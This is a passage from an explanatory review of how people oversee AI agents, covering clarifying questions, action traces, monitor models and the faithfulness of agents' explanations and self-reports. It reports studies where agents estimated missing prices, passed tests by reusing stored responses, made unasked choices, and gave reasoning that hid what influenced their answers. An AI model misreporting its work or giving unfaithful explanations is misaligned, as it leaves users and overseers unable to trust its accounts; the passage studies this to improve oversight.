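The figures fit that account, but they don't show that experienced users are watching closely. Someone who has turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if attention stayed the same. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. In about 91% of turns they did not interrupt, and they could have been satisfied with what they saw or doing something else. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026,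 Claude Code asked for approval of actions by default. New users who now start in auto mode may never approve actions one by one, and the study can't show whether they learn when to step in without that experience.

Claude also stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 pauses and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

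| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
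| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's pauses were about what the user wanted or which approach they preferred, and only about a tenth were about permission. People most often interrupted Claude to supply information that it lacked or had got wrong, which suggests that it missed some questions it should have asked. Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To find out whether it does, someone would have to judge individual pauses and look for moments when Claude should have paused but didn't.

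### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, includes guidance on when they should ask. It gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under the spec, a model should avoid such mistakes by working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking when appropriate. It should take extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse.

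OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025. Under the first, an agent may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, like a consultant working under a contract. The scope covers permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs. Under the second, the agent should minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer steps it can undo. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update mentions no change to either principle.

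The word "implicitly" is hard to apply. A parent who asks for a trip to Lisbon has implicitly agreed to a search for flights, and probably to a reasonable choice of seats, but the agent needs to find out whether they have agreed to a non-refundable fare. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Together, these rules produce roughly the same behaviour as Horvitz's calculation, with the agent guessing when a wrong guess would do little harm and asking otherwise. But they contain no numbers, so the model has to decide how much doubt justifies a question.

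According to Anthropic's study, the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. Anthropic treats this as a safety measure alongside permissions and human oversight. It therefore emphasises the model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty more than OpenAI's principles do, which focus more on the scope the user has agreed to. The difference matters when an agent is confident but wrong. An agent that asks only when uncertain would buy the non-refundable fare, while one that checks the agreed scope might notice that nobody had mentioned non-refundable tickets.

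Neither kind of guidance is an enforced limit. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. A product's settings can also discourage clarifying questions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A user who has read only Anthropic's general statements could therefore expect more questions than they will get.

### When nobody answers

A question helps only if somebody answers it in time. Suppose the agent finds the right flights at 11 p.m., when both parents are asleep, and the price rises at midnight. Horvitz's example leaves out the effect of waiting for an answer, which here could be worse than the interruption.

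Researchers on adjustable autonomy, the study of how people and machines pass control back and forth, were working on this problem well before language-model agents, and Mirsky and colleagues summarise their work. An agent in these systems can act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control. It chooses by comparing how well the person would decide with how well it would decide itself, and by considering the likely delay and the effort of coordinating. Later versions cover decisions with a deadline and actions that somebody can stop halfway. Handing a decision to a person doesn't help if that person lacks the time, the expertise or enough information about what has happened so far.

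For the midnight fare, this suggests that the agent needs a strategy with several steps. It could message one parent, try the other after 20 minutes, and place a free hold on the seats if neither replies. If the airline offers no hold, the agent has to choose between buying without permission and losing the fare. The parents could settle that beforehand with a rule such as "buy if it's refundable, otherwise wait". Mirsky and colleagues suggest adapting methods from drone flight planning, where an operator limits the drone's choices without specifying every action.

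Liang and colleagues' format handles part of this by giving each kind of message a different effect on the work. A permission request stops the agent completely. A request for clarification pauses only the part of the task that depends on the answer, so the agent could go on comparing hotels while it waits to hear about the flights. A notification doesn't pause anything. For questions that can wait, the agent saves its place, shuts down and resumes when the reply arrives. By then the parent's answer may be several hours old, so before paying, the agent should check that the fare is still the one they agreed to.

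## Can users find an agent's mistakes by checking its work?

When the agent reports that the Lisbon trip is booked, the parent can still check the steps it took. A mistake found that evening may be easy to fix. But experiments published in 2026 found that people often miss errors when they check, although the checkpoint schedule in *When Should Users Check?* assumes that they notice them.

### What an action trace contains

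Magentic-UI is an open-source research agent from Microsoft that operates a browser, runs code and edits files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how it presents its work. The screen shows a written record on one side and the agent's browser on the other. Together they make up a typical action trace:

- **Plan:** a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts.
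- **Actions:** a line of text for each thing the agent does, grouped under the plan step it belongs to. An icon beside the text opens the matching screenshot.
- **Summaries:** a short account of each finished step, which replaces the individual actions unless the user opens them again.
- **Screenshots:** pictures of the browser taken at regular intervals. While the agent works, the user can also watch the browser live.
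- **Final answer:** a written result, with any files the agent has made.

Users can check the agent's final answer by reviewing its actions or asking follow-up questions. In Mozannar and colleagues' example, an employee has the agent book a shuttle to work, then reviews its actions to confirm that it booked the right one.

Few people check an agent's work thoroughly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly spot-checked their agents' work, and adds that any such review depends on what the agent includes in its written summary.

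### Errors people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

In the first study, participants used the standard trace and ran three tasks at once, since people often do something else while a slow agent works. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

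| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Most of the errors were small steps with large effects. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket held two.

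Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed. Some saw a warning sign but carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to condense the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display gave a written explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would not bring guests to the museum. The researchers prepared all three by hand. Participants could still open the full trace.

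Each participant judged three finished answers with each display, two of them wrong.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants also took the longest with it. On average, they liked the specification most and the full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, they ranked the full trace first because of its detail.

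### Faster checking without better checking

The final interface attached the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

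Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the standard trace) ÷ s

Here s is the combined standard deviation of the two conditions, a measure of how widely results typically spread. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to overstate the gap. For example, people who missed an error rated their confidence at an average of 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard trace, a gap of 1.18. The combined standard deviation was about 1.34, so the gap was about 0.88 standard deviations, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value means the new interface had the lower average, which is an improvement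 when the measure is time.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

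The difference in accuracy is two judgements, 37 correct out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that both were about correct answers. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new design did not help them find more errors.

The gain in speed is uncertain because its interval includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the same 12 people made several judgements each.

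With the standard trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer were less confident (3.64) than people who rightly accepted one (5.05), so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the two groups were almost equally confident (4.82 and 4.71). If this effect on confidence is real, the new interface removes that warning, and a parent who double-checks only the bookings that feel doubtful would check wrong ones no more often than right ones.

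Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. A finished product would have to generate the ticks automatically, which could add more errors.

### How a sensible process hides a wrong step

In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

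Users can miss an agent's mistakes when they check its steps, because the description of a step can be the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. "Looked up the school's April holidays" could describe an agent that read this year's dates or one that read last year's. A parent reading the plan for a trip would approve of every step either way. The flowchart consisted almost entirely of such descriptions, which may be why people found the fewest errors with it.

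Hiding the process also causes problems. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether a review's author had a child. People who used the specification often felt lost without the sequence of events and returned to the full trace more often than people who used the other displays. An overview of the process can reveal a bad method, but to find a mistake within a step, the user has to open that step and compare it with the source.

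Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see a screenshot for every requirement they had thought of. When one claim had several screenshots, some people did not look at every one. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

A trace also covers only what the agent looked at. A screenshot can show that a flight costs $420 but not that there was no cheaper one on a site the agent never opened. Participants were aware of this gap, and several wanted to run their own search to see whether anything was missing.

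### When the user's idea of a correct answer changes

Some errors in these studies were matters of opinion. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Only two people noticed that the agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. It consistently assumed that the family did live there when it priced the nearby children's museum. The agent seems to have followed whatever each website made easiest, since the aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency and the museum listed all its prices on one page.

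Participants also changed their minds as they watched. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the results. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five were enough.

People often can't say exactly what they want until they see what is available. A parent may be happy with a 6 a.m. flight until they learn that the hotel room won't be ready before 3 p.m. A checklist written at the start would mark that flight as correct. The parent needs to see the agent's assumptions and be able to change one without starting again. Several participants asked to return to a step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

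### Hidden defects in code

Programming tasks with written requirements largely avoid this problem, because the code either meets them or doesn't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* to test how people check a coding agent's work. One of the researchers, Pattie Maes, had argued for delegation in the debates with Shneiderman.

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a hidden defect but passed a set of automatic checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

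People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable data. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they missed. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the defect.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), although this includes time spent fixing it. These results suggest that asking yourself whether you checked more carefully than usual is more useful than asking whether you are sure.

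People who rated themselves as better programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not clearly related to success. If that holds more widely, people don't learn to check work by delegating it often. Agents are also most attractive for jobs their users can't do, which are the jobs those users are least able to check. This problem would get worse over time if users' skills faded, as Bainbridge described in plant operators.

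### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without following this sequence.

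Nearly everyone checked the work in some way, but many of the checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant "assumed the solution was correct" when the tests and automatic checks passed.

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but a hidden defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by a full refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. A person has to ask what could go wrong with this particular program to think of that test. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the program's defect but did not recognise it.

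People fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. They had seen how their first three solutions turned out between the two halves. That feedback may have helped, or they may have improved with practice. Their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right.

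The 39% figure depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason. Developers might check their own projects more carefully, but those projects are much larger.

### A short-lived effect of visible failure

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

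This result is tentative because only six people were in the second group and the tasks differed between the groups, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, people did about as well on hidden defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, people will check less carefully as agents improve, because they will see fewer failures that remind them to check.

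### Pointing out choices the agent didn't mention

Instead of expecting users to find the important step in a long trace, designers could have a second model look for it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, created AgentMonBench to test how well such a model, called a monitor, can find consequential choices in software work and point to the evidence. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

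- The researchers removed several requirements from a task's description, and the monitor has to find the choices in the finished code that the description no longer covers.
- They changed five behaviours in a program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests, and the monitor has to find the changes.
- They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the choice that needed the user's approval.

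They also propose organising the record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software, without a model, groups each user request with the agent's actions and reply, and keeps links to the original text. The monitor can then more easily compare what the user asked for with what the agent did and what it reported. For code, the software groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it.

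Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. On the real sessions, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases when they read the raw record, and in 37% to 61% when they read the organised record. All eight did better with the organised record. For three of the monitors, the average with the raw record fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. Organising the record raised the average on the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

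A monitor must also avoid false alarms. The researchers tested three monitors for this on 50 real sessions that contained a choice worth raising and 50 that did not.

| Monitor | Flagged, of sessions with a choice worth raising (raw → organised) | Flagged, of sessions without one (raw → organised) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

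GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its alerts carried little information. GLM-5.3 was much more selective, but its alerts could still be mostly wrong in everyday use. If 10 out of 100 sessions contained a choice worth raising, GLM-5.3 with the organised record would correctly flag about 5 of those 10 and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

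Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex, which reviewed its own work on five research tasks based on documented failures. In one, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, but the plan didn't give priority to either accuracy or recall (the share of the relevant items that the program finds). Without the review, Codex chose accuracy without asking the user, and the setting it picked raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user, who knowingly made the same choice. In another task, the review revealed that a test of a live connection had passed only because it reused a stored response. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without, so the cases show that the method can work but not how often it does.

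AgentMonBench measures monitors, not people. Participants using the interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues still missed 11 of 24 errors, even though it already listed the agent's assumptions. Such a list probably helps users correct an agent's choices more than it helps them find its mistakes. A parent who reads "assumed you don't need checked bags" can correct it at once because they know the answer, but to check "school holidays confirmed" they have to look at the school's calendar.

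### Checking a spreadsheet step by step

Another approach is to have the user check the agent's decisions one at a time while it works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that works this way. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks the formula instead of 500 highlighted numbers.

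The user can ask about a step or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two. The researchers added branches after an earlier study in which five of eight people hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict what else would change.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then used PISTA for one financial task and an ordinary version of the same agent for another. The ordinary version made all its changes at once and summarised them.

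| Measure | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of an instruction | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

With PISTA, people gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, including how its formulas worked, and could correct it with much shorter instructions. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But their spreadsheets were barely more accurate. The small difference in problems detected could easily be due to chance, and the count includes problems that the software pointed out.

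Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their results so far support the claim that this helps people understand and steer the work, but not that it makes the output more accurate. This approach also suits spreadsheets better than travel, because a user can try two versions of a formula but can't buy two sets of flights to compare them.

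Participants also trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this gives trust a better basis. But one participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" because they trusted PISTA more, even though people using it still got nearly half of the subtasks wrong.

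## Do an agent's own explanations help users understand its decisions?

A parent who doesn't want to read the action trace can ask the agent why it chose a flight. It might reply, "I picked the 9 a.m. flight because the evening one would put you over budget." This reply is much quicker to read than a list of clicks. But the model generates the reason the same way it generates any other text, and a convincing reason may have little to do with how the agent chose the flight.

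Three qualities of an explanation are easy to confuse:

- A **persuasive** explanation makes the user more likely to accept the decision.
- A **faithful** explanation reflects what actually produced the decision.
- A **useful** explanation helps the user accept good decisions and reject bad ones.

Suppose the agent chose the 9 a.m. flight because it was the first result on the page. Its explanation that the evening flight was over budget would be unfaithful but persuasive, and still useful if the evening flight really did cost too much. "It was at the top of the list" would be faithful but unpersuasive, and useful because it would prompt the parent to look at other flights. A complete record of the model's calculations could be faithful but useless to a parent who can't read it.

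### Earlier findings on explanations and reliance

Well before language models wrote explanations, researchers found that explanations could persuade people without helping them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises several of these studies. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people a system's confidence brought their trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right.

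Explanations from language models had a similar effect in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. People relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

Agreeing with the AI more often leads to better decisions when the AI knows more than the person, but worse ones when the person knows more. A parent often knows something the AI doesn't, such as that one of the children gets sick on buses.

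### When people know something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to play hiring managers and judge 40 invented candidates each. A formula determined the right answer from three ratings (education, experience and personality fit), and personality fit counted most. Participants had to work out the pattern from ten past hiring decisions.

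For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had only education and experience to go on. For the last 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have this information. Participants made one decision alone and another after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only an "AI is thinking" animation before the recommendation, another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and the rest saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

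| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating, and their decisions became more accurate. But people who saw reasoning changed their behaviour less, and their accuracy improved less, although they knew exactly what the AI was missing. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference to how often they agreed with the AI.

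The gain compares accuracy on the last 20 candidates with accuracy on the first 20, so it also shrinks if people do better on the first 20. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when the person and the AI had the same information, so any loss on the last 20 candidates was smaller than the 3.2-point difference between the first and last columns.

Participants also didn't see the model's original reasoning. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model rewrite it as three reasons that "support the final decision", in the style of someone still working towards an answer. The experiment therefore tested a one-sided argument presented as reasoning, and its results apply better to the tidy summaries that many products display than to unedited reasoning, which may contain doubts and false starts.

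### Comparing traces, summaries and arguments

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly.

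Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | False trust |
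|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For example, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so 54 of the 129 answers they accepted were wrong, a false trust of 41.9%.

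In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than they increased acceptance of right ones. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

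The participants' ratings show more clearly that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. A separate model wrote the one-sided arguments after being given the answers, so the arguments could not describe how the first model had reached those answers. Yet in 83.0% of cases, people said these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged the answer correctly 66.7% of the time, perhaps because a confusing trace was often a sign of a wrong answer.

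For the trip, a two-sided explanation might be: "This flight is direct and $300 under budget, but the fare is non-refundable and you would land six hours before check-in." The parent can weigh those facts without knowing how the agent searched. However, half the answers in this experiment were wrong. If an agent is nearly always right, always including an argument against its choice could lead people to reject good choices.

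### Missing steps and a confident tone

An explanation can also have its own flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable, along with its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants answered whether it contained an error.

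| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but to notice a missing step, they have to think of something the text leaves out. People who missed a flaw trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the real explanations the researchers examined from six models, appearing in roughly 56–68% of those explanations. Some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating, and some participants may have ignored the planted gaps for the same reason.

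Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". With neutral wording, 47.0% of people reported an error, compared with 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust was 2.70 in both cases. These percentages seem to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which people already tended to overlook. A parent might therefore be less likely to question "this is clearly the best hotel for your family" than "this may be the best hotel", although "clearly" adds no evidence.

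### Does displayed reasoning reflect the basis for a decision?

These experiments measured how people respond to explanations, but researchers have to test the model to find out whether an explanation is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the factors that caused a decision and correctly describes how they led to it, though it can leave out minor details of the computation. "I chose this flight because of the price" is faithful only if the price determined the choice and the explanation omits no other important cause, such as the flight's position on the page.

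A model can give the right answer and still describe its method wrongly. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59. Researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found that it partly used something like a table of memorised sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

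A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should say so. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Across 498 questions, individual models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer would usually miss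 the hint's influence.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify the explanations. Young reports that three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can make models seem less faithful than they are.

#### From reasons to actions

An agent's explanation also has to match what it does next. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had three language models play poker and state a decision before each move. When the models had to put their decision on a labelled line, their actions contradicted it 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. An earlier method, which tried to extract the decision from ordinary sentences, gave rates of 22% to 26% for two of the models, mainly because it counted options they had considered and rejected as decisions.

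The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it should raise if its chance of winning was more than five percentage points above a threshold of 16.7%. It estimated its chance at 42%, but then decided only to match the other player's bet. In one run, it broke its own stated rule in 13.9% of decisions, nearly always by being too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut this to 6.8%. If personal agents behave similarly, a statement of what the agent will do, such as "I will now pay $1,900", would predict its behaviour better than the reason it gives for paying.

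#### Which steps mattered?

Even when a model's reasoning did affect its answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts were important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by having the model finish the problem many times from just before the step and many times from just after it:

Importance of a step = chance of reaching the same final answer after the step − chance of reaching it before the step

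In one geometry problem from a study by Du and colleagues, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the position of one point. The two remarks look equally important, but the first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other models that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. The study used small models, mostly on maths, so the result may not fully apply to the strongest agents.

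#### Imperfect explanations can still help with prediction

An explanation that leaves out one influence may still describe how a model usually decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations from 18 models helped other models predict their behaviour. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. The predictor then had to guess what that model would answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

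Normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30% of the original errors removed. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information another model can't supply.

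But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women on the other side, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues used models as predictors, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict a model's behavior, and made them more confident. Higher confidence is not always an improvement, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface seemed to make people more confident even when they had missed errors.

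Users have little information about how faithful a product's explanations are. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of their own behavior, partly because a model can give a different explanation each time. So one faithful explanation is weak evidence that the next will be faithful.

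### What self-reports leave out

When an agent finishes a task, it also writes an account of what it did, called a self-report. This is easier to check than the reasons it gives for its decisions, because software logs the agent's tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compares the agent's stated plan, its logged actions and its final message in 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code.

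They first sort everything into six types of action, such as reading, editing and running a program. Two of their measures are:

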